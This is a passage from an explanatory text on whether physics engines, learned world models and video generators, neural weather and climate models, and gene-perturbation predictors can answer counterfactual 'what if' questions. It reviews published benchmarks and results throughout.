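Some cognitive scientists think that people predict physical events by running an approximate simulation in their minds. In 2013, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum asked people whether towers of blocks would fall. People's answers closely matched those of a physics engine working from slightly inaccurate block positions. On this view, as Duan and colleagues describe it, people also judge whether something caused an outcome by imagining the scene without it and checking whether the outcome still happens, much as the engineer simulates pump 17's Tuesday again, this time with coolant.

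Critics point to people's systematic mistakes, which a roughly accurate simulation should not make. In experiments from around 1980, many people predicted that a ball leaving a curved tube would keep curving, but it goes straight. In 2020, Ludwin-Peery and colleagues found that people often rated two physical events together as more likely than one of them alone. Counting simulation outcomes could never give that result, because every run that contains both events also contains each one.

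According to rival theories, people use simple rules, such as expecting the faster object in a collision to be the lighter one. People may well use simulation for some judgments and rules for others, which would explain both sets of findings. Either way, the tower experiment shows that an inexact simulation can be useful for everyday predictions.

### What differentiable and parallel engines have changed

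A differentiable engine calculates how much its output would change if each input changed slightly. A program can use these slopes to fit thousands of parameters far faster than by trying values at random. Suppose a gauge shows that an uncooled pump settles at 92 degrees instead of the predicted 100. At k = 25, the steady temperature changes by −P/k² = −3.2 degrees for each extra watt per degree. To lower the prediction by 8 degrees, the program raises k by 2.5, to 27.5, which gives 92.7 degrees. A second adjustment, to about 27.8, gives 92.0. Duan and colleagues describe a 2018 differentiable engine that inferred the masses of colliding billiard balls and needed less data than earlier neural networks.

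Slopes are less useful when a small change has no effect or a sudden one. Whether a seal fails is a yes-or-no outcome, so its slope with respect to k is zero except at the point where the answer changes. Contacts that suddenly start or stop cause a similar problem.

Parallel engines use graphics processors to run thousands of simulations at once. Aljalbout and colleagues credit them with major advances in robot walking, grasping and drone flight. The faster simulation can come with less detailed physics. Le Lidec and colleagues note that two such engines, Isaac Gym and Brax, use very simple contact models. Parallel engines have not replaced older ones. According to *Embodied First Exam* (2026), which brings together many robot tests, most of its test suites use MuJoCo, mainly on ordinary processors.

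The engineer can run many simulations in parallel to give the insurer a probability instead of a single overconfident answer. She could simulate pump 17 on Tuesday 10,000 times, with different starting temperatures and seal strengths, each as common as she thinks it is in the fleet. She would keep the runs in which the pump fails after 16 minutes without coolant and repeat them with coolant on. The share of repeated runs in which the pump survives is the probability that coolant would have saved it. These are the three steps of an SCM counterfactual, with physical equations in place of structural ones. The probability reflects only the conditions she included, so it won't account for a worn bearing if none of the simulated pumps has one.

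## Can a learned simulator replace a physics-based one?

A physics engine needs people to write its equations and measure its parameters. A learned simulator, a neural network trained to do the same job, avoids most of that work. The pump company could train one on videos and gauge readings from past runs, and the network might pick up effects that the engineers left out of their equations, such as wear. Learned simulators already compete with physics-based models in weather forecasting, and some generate video that is hard to tell from real footage. They are much less dependable at predicting what a change would do.

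### What a learned simulator predicts

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, review 200 works on world models and describe three main designs.

A video generator predicts the pixels themselves. Given a picture of a pump and the instruction "open the coolant valve", it produces frames that might follow. Autoregressive generators add one piece of video at a time, using the earlier pieces as input. Diffusion generators start from random noise and remove it in steps until a clear picture remains. GameNGen, a diffusion model trained on 900 million frames of the video game *Doom*, responds to a player's key presses at about 20 frames per second. People could tell its output from the real game only 58% to 60% of the time.

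A latent-state model compresses each observation into a short list of numbers and predicts how the list will change. For a pump, some of those numbers might come to track the seal's temperature, although nobody assigns them meanings in advance. Ha and Schmidhuber introduced the modern form of this design in 2018. A program can learn to act by practicing inside the model's predictions, which is faster and safer than practicing on real pumps. A later version, DreamerV3, learned to act in more than 150 environments without retuning.

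A joint-embedding model also predicts a compressed description of the future, but it does not have to turn that description back into a picture. It can therefore leave out unpredictable details, such as reflections on the pump housing. V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than a million hours of internet video and 62 hours of robot recordings, and could then control a robot arm that was not in its training data. It took about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for a method that generates video. However, an engineer cannot read the predicted seal temperature from a joint-embedding model's output.

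### Good forecasts from the wrong rule

A simple rule can predict the pump temperatures from section 7 perfectly without representing heat or coolant. The rule is that successive changes in temperature shrink by a constant ratio, so the last three readings are enough to predict the next one. For example, if an uncooled seal reads 80, 81 and 81.95 degrees at 100-second intervals, the changes are 1 and 0.95. The next change should be about 0.90, which gives 82.85 degrees, the same figure as the simulation in section 7. The rule works just as well for a cooled pump, because the changes in its temperature also shrink by a constant ratio as it approaches its final value.

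Suppose the operator switches the coolant on at 81.95 degrees. The next simulated temperature is 79.8 degrees, but the rule still predicts 82.85. The rule is also wrong at the second reading, then right from the third onward. If operators rarely touch the valve during a run, these errors barely affect the rule's average score on ordinary recordings. The rule also cannot answer the insurer's question about pump 17, because the rule contains no coolant setting to change.

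Astronomy has a famous example of this difference. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet and r is the distance between them. Newton's law also lets an astronomer work out what would happen if the sun were twice as heavy.

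Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network that learns to predict planetary orbits, as Kepler did, also learns the Newtonian mechanics that explains them. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means that the predictions account for all the variation.

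They then trained the network further to predict forces, giving it the true force at 1% of the points on orbits in our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. Next they trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance. When a model received the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same search found Newton's law every time.

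This experiment measures what a network readily learns from a few new examples. The network could still contain information about forces in a form that the extra training did not use. But the result matters in practice, because an engineer who wants to adapt a forecasting network to a new question faces much the same task as Vafa and colleagues.

They found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Networks that nearly always chose legal moves tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. This qualifies the finding in section 4 that such networks represent the board, since a network may represent only as much of it as its task requires.

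*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure on orbits partly to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were neighbors. Liu and colleagues instead gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not build up.

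The number of past positions then determined what the network encoded. With 100 positions, its internal values contained an almost exact description of the ellipse (R² of about 0.998) and a rougher one of the force (about 0.9). With only the last two, it encoded the force more accurately (about 0.999) than the ellipse. The network with the longer history made better forecasts, so choosing by forecast accuracy would have meant choosing the network that encoded Kepler's ellipse more accurately than Newton's force.

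Liu and colleagues show that an ordinary network can encode a force, but their test is easier than the original. A planet's last two positions and its next one almost determine the force on it, so a network that predicts accurately from two positions must compute something close to the force. The sun also had the same mass in every orbit, so the experiment does not show whether the network could predict the effect of a heavier sun.

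### CausalCascade: deleting a domino

This problem is harder for video generators, because they have to infer the objects as well as the laws. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalCascade, a test built from 50 simulated scenes containing 954 rigid objects. In a typical scene, a ball tips a seesaw, which starts a row of dominoes. A video model receives the first frame and a written description, and must generate what follows. Li and colleagues compared the videos from nine open models with the simulator's own.

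The overlap score is the area where both videos show motion divided by the area where either does. The average was 0.194 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the motion also had to happen at the same moment, the average fell to 0.043. The best model, Wan2.2-I2V-A14B, scored 0.312 and 0.080. The models therefore had some success at predicting where things would move but very little at predicting when.

Describing the whole chain of events in the prompt helped the models include the right events. The average score on questions about what happened in the video rose from 0.193 to 0.325, while the strict overlap rose only to 0.067. Stretching and shifting the videos in time to find the best match raised the overlap further, to 0.104, so most of the mismatch was not due to timing.

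Li and colleagues also made 2,832 altered versions of the scenes by deleting, moving or resizing an object or changing its mass, and simulated each one. They tested the video models on 225 pairs of original and altered scenes. The effect score measures whether motion starts or stops where the change should cause it to. The preservation score measures whether motion that the change should not affect stays the same. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

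| Change to one object | Pairs | Effect: average | Effect: best model | Preservation: average | Preservation: best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 50 | 0.034 | 0.045 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Move it | 50 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Resize it | 50 | 0.033 | 0.055 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Change its mass | 75 | 0.028 | 0.036 | 0.16 | 0.27 |

Changing the mass doesn't alter the first frame, so the change is specified only in the text. But the models did little better when the change was visible. In one scene, moving one domino should have stopped the chain before it reached a fork, but Wan2.2-I2V-A14B still showed most of the dominoes beyond the fork falling.

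These scores are harsh because a picture and a short description do not fully specify friction or the exact spacing of the dominoes, and small differences grow along a chain of collisions. Even a good physics engine would score lower if it ran on guesses for those values.

But people who inspected 90 of the videos found much cruder errors. An engineer could not use a video with such errors to decide whether a pump would survive. In 51 videos something moved without a cause, and in 47 an object responded wrongly to a collision or a loss of support. Sometimes one ball turned into several. In 84% of the videos, the first error was either an inconsistency in an object or the scene, or a required event that never happened or happened wrongly.

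### Do closed models do better?

CausalCascade covers only open models, but two other tests include commercial ones. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests five closed and four open models on 319 pairs of prompts about driving and robot arms. The prompts in each pair share a real starting image and differ in one physical detail. For example, a van drives alongside a car, and the car either accelerates or brakes hard. Neither prompt mentions which vehicle ends up ahead.

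Another AI model judged whether each pair of videos differed in the right way. No model scored above 52%. The best closed models did considerably better than the open ones, which scored about 28%. The models averaged 40.4% on changes in force or speed, which are easy to see, and 14.2% on changes in surface friction. Cai and colleagues suspect that the models respond more to how visible a change is than to the physics behind it.

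Yue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PhyCoVE*, tested newer commercial models on a task closer to a counterfactual. Each model receives a complete video and an instruction such as making a toy duck 5.5 times heavier, and must show how the same scene would then have gone. There are 533 such edits, nearly all with a simulated correct answer, and they involve rigid objects, soft objects and liquids. For a quantity q, such as how far a ball rolls, the basic score is

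(q in the generated video − q in the original) / (q in the correct answer − q in the original)

If the ball rolls 100 centimeters in the original and should roll 200 after the edit, a model that shows it rolling 113 centimeters scores 0.13. Overshooting lowers the score, and a change in the wrong direction makes it negative. GPT-6 Astra also gave each video two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how well its change matched the correct one and one for how physically plausible its motion looked.

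| Model | Share of the change reproduced | Match with the correct change (1–5) | Plausible motion (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 (commercial) | 0.134 | 2.20 | 4.39 |
| Seedance 2.5 (commercial) | 0.126 | 2.07 | 4.42 |
| Wan 3.0 (commercial) | 0.113 | 1.99 | 4.41 |
| Kling 4.0 (commercial) | 0.107 | 1.88 | 4.41 |
| JoyAI-Video-Edit (open) | 0.100 | 1.86 | 4.15 |
| Kiwi-Edit (open) | −0.005 | 1.86 | 4.03 |
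| OmniWeaving (open) | −0.182 | 1.56 | 4.05 |

Two of the models scored below 0, the score for returning the original video unchanged. The last two columns show that all seven models produced motion that looked plausible but rarely matched what the edit would have caused, so watching a video is a poor way to check it. On this test, the best commercial model was only slightly ahead of the best open one. Yue and colleagues found that the models often erased an object without removing its effects on the rest of the scene, and hardly responded to changes in quantities such as mass.

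### Setting and reading the state

An engineer using a physics engine can set the seal's temperature to 40 degrees, run the simulation and read the temperature an hour later. Most learned simulators have no such controls. Wang and colleagues checked 163 of the systems in their review for the kinds of information that a conventional simulator provides:

| The system provides | Systems |
|---|---|
| Repeated interaction, with new actions as the simulation runs | 87 |
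| The position or state of the camera, vehicle or robot in use | 65 |
| Sensor readings beyond ordinary pictures, such as depth | 45 |
| A reward or a signal that the task is over | 20 |
| States of other named objects, or physical parameters such as friction | 6 |

The last row matters most for causal questions. Telling a video generator to "make the seal cooler" is only a rough equivalent of do(T = 40), because nobody can verify what temperature the model used or whether it changed something else. Of the 163 systems, 157 lacked the feature in that row according to their published descriptions, though a few may have features that their papers omit. The six exceptions include OrbiSim, which keeps an explicit physical state for each object and renders the images with a separate component.

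Rerunning a past event, as the insurer's question requires, also means holding the random elements fixed. Li and colleagues did this in CausalCascade by using the same random seed for both videos in a pair. Wang and colleagues found little published evidence on whether learned simulators give the same result when rerun.

Adding causal structure to a latent-state model can help it predict the effects of interventions. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (Ding, Lai and colleagues, 2026) added a module that arranges the latent numbers in a causal graph without loops. The tests included a simulation of three bodies attracting one another by gravity. After an intervention on one body's position or speed, the model had to pick the correct next state from a list of candidates. In one setup, the module raised the share of correct first choices from 11% to 41%, and ordinary prediction remained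 competitive. However, the training could use the simulator's true states to give the latent numbers a physical meaning. A company with only videos of its pumps would not have those states.

### Weather: where networks beat equations

Weather is the best case for learned simulators. Conventional forecasts divide the atmosphere into cells and solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Neural models learn from decades of weather data to predict the atmosphere's next state. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, so they depend on the equations even when they outperform conventional forecasts.

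Learned simulators can often replace physics-based ones for ordinary weather forecasts. When the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began operating its neural model AIFS in February 2025, it reported improvements of up to 20% over its physics-based model on some measures, using about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. Google DeepMind's GenCast, published in 2024, produces many possible forecasts instead of one. It was more accurate than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 measures, and one specialized chip could generate a 15-day forecast in eight minutes.

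Several studies found that physics-based models still predicted record-breaking weather better than neural networks, which have seen few or no examples of it. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that the comparison was unsuitable because those studies used single forecasts that aim at different quantities.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of 45 degrees tomorrow and a 90% chance of 38, and the local record is 42. A network trained to minimize squared error will predict the average, 38.7 degrees, and will appear to have missed the possible record. A probabilistic model can report the 10% chance. Wessel and colleagues tested probabilistic neural models on extreme heat over land, and the models clearly beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in every region and at every forecast length tested, including for records.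 Measurements from weather stations confirmed the result.

This is strong evidence that networks can predict somewhat beyond their training data. But forecasting involves only association, so we need a separate test to find out how the same network would respond if somebody altered the atmosphere.

### Disturbing the atmosphere

Some neural weather models pass such tests. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) describes an experiment that placed patches of swell on an otherwise calm ocean, a state far outside the training data. The model moved the long swells across the ocean as wave theory predicts, and its winds generated new waves.

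Other results depend on the model. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) tested FourCastNet, Aurora, Prithvi WxC and GraphCast by supplying perfect values for temperature, wind or pressure partway through a 60-day forecast. In the real atmosphere these quantities constrain one another, so correcting one should improve the others. The four models, all capable forecasters, behaved very differently. Two spread the correction sensibly to the other quantities, even in the tropics, where scientists had long assumed that this mostly fails.

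A learned simulator's stability can also be misleading. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence* (2025) reports that when researchers added noise to the starting data, FourCastNetv2 still predicted the hurricane's track accurately, but predicted its strength and duration less accurately. The model also produced coherent weather from incoherent starting conditions. This is useful when the noise is measurement error, but if an engineer deliberately sets an unusual starting state, a model that drifts back toward familiar weather no longer simulates the case she wants to study.

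### Warmer climates

Climate change is a much larger disturbance, and it exposes the same weakness as the company-wide coolant order in section 4. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a joint test of neural climate models, raised sea surface temperatures by 2 and 4 degrees Celsius. The models' responses differed far more than they had under the sea temperatures of recent decades. Some did not produce the extra warming expected over land, and three underestimated the warming over the ocean. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) likewise concludes that a model can reproduce the climate record it trained on without being physically consistent.

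Carbon dioxide adds a confounding problem. Its concentration and sea temperature have risen together for decades, so the historical record gives a network little basis for separating their effects. Researchers can get around this by training on physics-based simulations in which they change one and hold the other fixed. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) compares networks with SHiELD, a physics-based model, in a climate with three times the carbon dioxide and in one with the sea 4 degrees warmer. With tripled carbon dioxide, one network still got some details wrong, producing too much very light precipitation and too little moderate precipitation.

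Networks trained on simulations can also miss slower processes. Zhang (2026), in *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, finds that such networks reproduce the temperature extremes of the physics-based models they imitate but lose the influence of earlier land conditions on later weather. A model must capture that influence to predict whether irrigating in spring would cool the summer.

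Learned simulators have done better with milder changes. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) tested neural ocean models on the climate of about 6,000 years ago, when Earth's orbit distributed sunlight differently over the seasons. The networks captured changes in the timing and size of the seasonal temperature cycle, and in how much temperatures varied. The test was designed to stay within the range of the training data, so it provides little evidence of how the networks would perform in a world 4 degrees warmer.

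### Mixing equations with networks

NeuralGCM, which Kochkov and colleagues introduced in 2024, solves equations for the large-scale movement of air and uses a neural network for the remaining processes, such as clouds and radiation. Its forecasts for up to 15 days ahead were about as good as those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Given sea temperatures, it could also simulate several decades of climate with a small fraction of the usual computation. But Kochkov and colleagues reported that it does not extrapolate to climates very different from today's.

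The model also has no input for carbon dioxide, as Zhang notes. A researcher can make the sea warmer in NeuralGCM, but cannot test the effect of changing carbon dioxide at a given sea temperature. The model's equations for air movement do not capture this effect, because carbon dioxide acts through radiation, which the neural network handles.

The same could happen with a hybrid model of the pumps. Suppose an engineer keeps the heat equation from section 7 and trains a network to supply k, the rate of heat loss, using logs from uncooled pumps only. The network would learn that k is 25 and predict temperatures for those pumps very well. If she then used the model to predict the effect of adding coolant, the network would still supply 25, and the equation, though correct, would give a steady temperature of 100 degrees instead of 60.

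## What happens when all four are tried on one problem, switching off a gene?

Biologists can check causal predictions about genes on a scale that few other fields can match. A human cell has about 20,000 genes that carry instructions for proteins. The cell makes RNA copies of its active genes, and researchers count the copies to measure each gene's activity. They can use a set of tools called CRISPR to silence a gene or make it more active, then measure how thousands of other genes respond. A model's task is to predict those responses before anyone runs the experiment.

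This is a question about intervention, and experiments provide the correct answers. Researchers usually treat a large batch of cells at once, and chance largely decides which gene is silenced in which cell, so comparing them with untreated cells is enough to measure the effect, as with the coin toss for coolant in section 1. Researchers still need predictions because 20,000 genes form about 200 million pairs, and silencing the same gene can have different effects in different kinds of cell.

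### Seven networks and four simple baselines

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models. Five were foundation models, which their developers had pre-trained on measurements from millions of cells. The other two, GEARS and CPA, learn from silencing and activation experiments. The comparison included four deliberately simple baselines:

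| Baseline | Prediction |
|---|---|
| No change | Every gene stays as active as in untreated cells |
| Additive | The effect of changing two genes is the sum of their separate effects, on a logarithmic scale |
| Mean | Every treatment has the same result, the average over all treatments in the training data |
| Linear | The mean, plus a correction that depends on which gene was changed |

The linear baseline gives each measured gene a list of ten numbers, g, and each silenced gene another ten, p. It predicts a measured gene's activity as gᵀWp + b, where b is the mean baseline's prediction and W is a ten-by-ten table of fitted weights.

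The first test used leukemia cells in which researchers had activated 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The networks trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other half. Every network had a larger error than the additive baseline, which uses no data on pairs.

The additive baseline cannot predict interactions, where the combined effect of two changes differs from the sum of their separate effects. In the pumps from section 1, load and coolant interact. With coolant on, high load multiplies the failure rate by six, from 5% to 30%. At low load, switching the coolant off doubles the rate, from 5% to 10%. Adding effects on a logarithmic scale means multiplying these factors, which gives 60% for an uncooled pump at high load, but the true rate is 50%. Biologists call this buffering, because the combined effect is smaller than expected.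 If the rate were above 60%, the interaction would be synergistic.

About 4% of the gene measurements showed an interaction. No network detected these interactions better than the no-change baseline, which in effect flags every pair whose separate effects are large. The networks rarely predicted synergy and were usually wrong when they did. For most genes, three of the foundation models gave nearly the same prediction whichever genes had been activated.

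The second test was to predict the effect of silencing genes that were never silenced in the training data. No network consistently beat the mean or the linear baseline. The method that consistently beat all the others was a version of the linear model that took its description of each silenced gene from experiments on a different type of cell. Descriptions learned from large collections of ordinary cell measurements helped only slightly more than random numbers. Observational data therefore did little to replace interventional data, which agrees with the theory in section 4.

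Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cells. But they asked the models' developers to review their code, which makes it less likely that the networks performed worse because they were used incorrectly.

### The dispute over scoring

A prediction that ignores which gene was silenced can still look accurate. *Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to changes that many treatments share. Silencing any one of many genes can stress a cell or stop it from dividing. In one dataset, 46% of treated cells were in the phase before DNA copying, compared with 25% of untreated cells. A common score is the correlation between the predicted and measured changes from untreated cells, so a model can score well by predicting only the shared changes.

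Similarly, if engineers cleaned every pump before modifying it, the modified pumps would run better than unmodified ones, and a model that always predicted an improvement would seem accurate even if the modifications did nothing. Across ten datasets, the correlation between GEARS's score and the amount of shared change was 0.95.

*Systema* therefore measures changes from the average treated cell instead. By this measure, every method scored poorly on genes not silenced in training, though a foundation model called scGPT did slightly better than the others. After extra training, scGPT could also partly identify genes whose silencing makes chromosomes unstable, scoring 0.73 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

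The mean baseline is useless to a biologist choosing which gene to silence, which supports some researchers' conclusion that the earlier tests hid the advantages of deep learning. But this does not overturn the result of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, because their main measure was the plain distance between predicted and measured activity, which Viñas Torné and colleagues found less sensitive to shared changes. The networks seem to contain some information about specific genes, but not enough to make their overall predictions better than the mean baseline.

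*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of score matters. It tested six prediction models and three baselines on data from seven studies. In one test on immune cells from unfamiliar donors, all nine had correlations above 0.9, yet their lists of the 50 most affected genes overlapped with the true lists by only about 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. On drugs with unfamiliar chemical structures, CPA correctly predicted the direction of about 81% of the significant changes, but its predicted responses were less than a third of the true size. A linear baseline got the size about right but the direction right only 49% of the time.

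Adding one set of experiments to the training data improved all six scores on average, but adding another set from the same study made all six worse.

*In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (Miladinovic, Höppe and colleagues, 2025) presents the large perturbation model, which learns from many kinds of experiment. The model represents the treatment, the quantity measured and the cell type as separate lists of numbers, so it can combine studies that overlap only partly. It beat GEARS, CPA and scGPT in every setting tested, and improved with more data. The competitors included the no-change baseline, but the main comparison does not mention the mean or linear baselines that had matched or beaten some of the same networks. The model also cannot make predictions for cell types missing from its training data.

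### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization in California, runs a yearly competition to predict responses in an unfamiliar type of cell. Arc's own model, State, has two parts, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Arc Institute Virtual Cell AI* (2026). One part learned from 167 million observational measurements how to describe cells, and the other learned from more than 100 million treated cells how treatments change those descriptions. Adduri and colleagues published State in the journal *Cell* in 2026, and Arc reports that it outperforms earlier methods on unfamiliar cells.

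GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reported that State was the starting baseline for the first challenge in 2025. More than 300 teams submitted final entries. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes how a simple statistical model from 1970 led the rankings for a while and finished 15th.

The 2026 challenge was harder. Teams received only untreated cells from six cell lines (populations of cells that researchers keep growing in the laboratory) and a list of genes to silence, according to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026). Three lines were for practice and three for the final test, with 300 genes to silence in each.

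The score averages six measures. On each, 0 means no better than predicting the average response for every gene, and 1 means as good as repeating the experiment, according to Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*. The median score in the practice phase was 0.071. These are some of the final results:

| Team | Final score | Basis of its predictions |
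|---|---|---|
| Illumina (1st) | 0.440 | Past experiments, including its own large collection |
| FlowState (2nd) | 0.335 | 222 datasets from published research, without a pre-trained foundation model |
| X-team (3rd) | 0.326 | Past experiments combined with a network trained on 37 million cells |
| VenusCell (102nd of 807) | 0.220 | Public data, with AI agents doing most of the research |

All the leading teams whose methods are known started from measurements of the effects of silencing the same gene in other cells. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that 298 of the 300 genes appeared in existing data from two other cell lines. The task was therefore mostly to transfer known effects to a new setting, as with the second pump site in section 2. But while the analyst in that example knew that the sites differed only in load, the teams had to work out from untreated cells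 which differences between cell lines mattered.

During VenusCell's development, predicting the average response of other cell lines gave a practice score of 0.108. Giving more weight to similar cell lines and enlarging the predicted effects raised the score to 0.132. Predicting the size of each response separately from its direction raised it to 0.179. Further refinements and more data brought it to 0.234, at a total cost of about $7,700.

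*A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two ideas to a related task, predicting how cells respond to infections and immune signals. The method averages the responses of other cell types, weighted by similarity, and adjusts the strength for each type. It uses no neural network, but it roughly matched or beat a standard deep model on at least eight of nine measures in each of four datasets.

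The winners' predictions had weaknesses. Silencing the same gene in different cell lines produced measured responses with a similarity of 0.55, but the top ten models in the practice phase predicted similarities of 0.77 to 0.89, so they underestimated how much the responses differ between cell lines. They also predicted too many changes. Silencing a gene typically altered 22 to 44 others significantly in the practice data, but Illumina's model predicted about 500. David Burke, one of Arc's AI advisers, said that the models still add little to a real measurement from another cell line.

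Illumina (2026) credits its win to its Billion Cell Atlas, a collection of silencing experiments. The size of its lead suggests that more experiments help. But FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second by making published datasets comparable.

### Knowledge graphs and genes that nobody has silenced

Transferring past results works only for genes that somebody has already silenced. GEARS, which Roohani, Huang and Leskovec (2023) introduced in *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, uses two graphs to make predictions for other genes:

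1. The program gives each gene two lists of numbers, one for how the gene responds to treatments and one for what changing it does to other genes.
2. A neural network blends each gene's lists with those of its neighbors. In the first graph, neighbors are genes whose activity rises and falls together. In the second, they are genes that take part in the same processes, according to a public database called the Gene Ontology.
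3. To predict the effect of silencing a gene, the program combines that gene's second list with every other gene's first list and computes the new activity levels.

Even if a gene has never been silenced, some of its neighbors in the graph may have been, so the second step still gives it a useful list. Similarly, an engineer might guess the effect of removing one valve from what happened when a colleague removed another valve in the same cooling circuit. The links in these graphs record similarity, not the causal claims described in section 6.

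Roohani and colleagues reported that GEARS had errors 30% to 50% lower than the alternatives for single genes that were new to the model, and a 53% improvement for pairs in which both genes were new. These tests compared GEARS with the no-change baseline, CPA and a method that passes effects along an inferred gene network. They left out the mean baseline, which later matched or beat GEARS on single genes in most of the ten *Systema* datasets.

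The graphs still seem to help. When Viñas Torné and colleagues measured changes relative to the average treated cell, only GEARS and scGPT avoided negative correlations on pairs of new genes. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues put GEARS's graph information into their linear model, which then did at least as well as GEARS, so the graph information was useful without the rest of the network. GEARS does worse on genes with few links, but it reports how uncertain each prediction is.

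Knowledge graphs can also help check a model's explanations. *PertReason* (Kim, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asks language models whether a treatment will raise, lower or not change a gene's activity, and by what route. For example, if gene A activates B and B inhibits C, then silencing A lowers B and so raises C. An explanation passes if its links form a connected path and include at least half of the links in a reference path from a knowledge graph. Models sometimes gave the right answer but described a mechanism that would change the gene's activity in the opposite direction. However, the reference paths are not proven mechanisms, because a program selects them to fit the known result and more than one path may fit.

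### Finding the network of causes

An SCM of a cell needs a causal graph showing which genes directly regulate which others. Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, tested whether algorithms can find this graph from silencing experiments. They first simulated networks of ten genes with five arrows, and silenced each gene in turn. The score below runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes false arrows more than missing ones:

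| Method | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AVICI | A neural network pre-trained on simulated SCMs | 0.92 |
| DCDI | Adjusts all possible arrows at once, as NOTEARS does | 0.90 |
| Mean Difference | Draws an arrow from a silenced gene to the genes whose average activity changes | 0.80 |
| GIES | A version of GES that uses interventional data | 0.76 |
| GRNBoost2 | Predicts each gene from the others, without using information on which was silenced | 0.53 |

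The causal methods did well here because they can separate direct effects from indirect ones. If A regulates B and B regulates C, Mean Difference also draws a false arrow from A to C. GRNBoost2 often drew arrows backward.

The advantage disappeared in larger, noisier networks. AVICI and DCDI needed thousands of simulated cells to be competitive. DCDI could not finish within 48 hours on networks of more than 50 genes, and GIES did not finish on some networks of more than 80. Real instruments also miss many RNA molecules, so active genes can appear silent. When Sprengel and Velten added this kind of noise to networks of 40 genes, Mean Difference did best. With only ten genes, GIES still did well despite the noise. It found 92% of the true arrows, and 75% of the arrows it drew were correct.

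On real data from melanoma cells with 221 silenced genes, the methods produced almost entirely different graphs. Even the two most similar graphs shared only 4.8% of their combined arrows. Mean Difference scored highest again, but this is weaker evidence than the simulations. The true graph is unknown, so the scores measured how well the arrows matched changes in activity after silencing, which is also how Mean Difference chooses its arrows. Real gene networks also contain feedback loops, which GIES and DCDI cannot represent.

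These results are about discovering a causal graph, so they do not show how well an SCM would predict the effect of silencing a gene if biologists already had the correct graph and equations.

### Simulating the chemistry of a whole cell

The simulator behind those artificial networks works much like the heat equation in section 7. In simplified form, the number of RNA copies of a gene, x, changes as

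dx/dt = production − decay rate × x + random noise

Suppose a cell makes 10 copies an hour and half the existing copies decay each hour, a decay rate of 0.5. Ignoring the noise, the number of copies settles at 10/0.5 = 20. If silencing another gene cuts production to 5 an hour, it settles at 10. To predict this for a real cell, a biologist has to know how production depends on every regulator, which the structure-learning methods struggle to find.

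Some researchers have built much fuller simulations of very simple organisms. In 2012, Karr and colleagues published a model of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes. They combined 28 submodels of processes such as metabolism and DNA copying, using data from more than 900 publications. Simulating one cell division took about ten hours, roughly as long as the real bacterium takes.

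When Karr and colleagues deleted genes from the simulation one at a time, it predicted with 79% accuracy whether the bacterium could live without each one. Always answering "essential" would have scored about as well, because earlier experiments had classed 382 of the bacterium's 482 protein-coding genes (also 79%) as essential.

In 2013, a later test by Sanghvi and colleagues provided better evidence. They compared simulated growth rates with new measurements of strains that each lacked one gene. Where the two disagreed, they used the model to identify particular reaction rates that were probably wrong and to predict new values, which laboratory tests confirmed. The statistical methods in this section could not have made such a prediction, because they contain no reaction rates.

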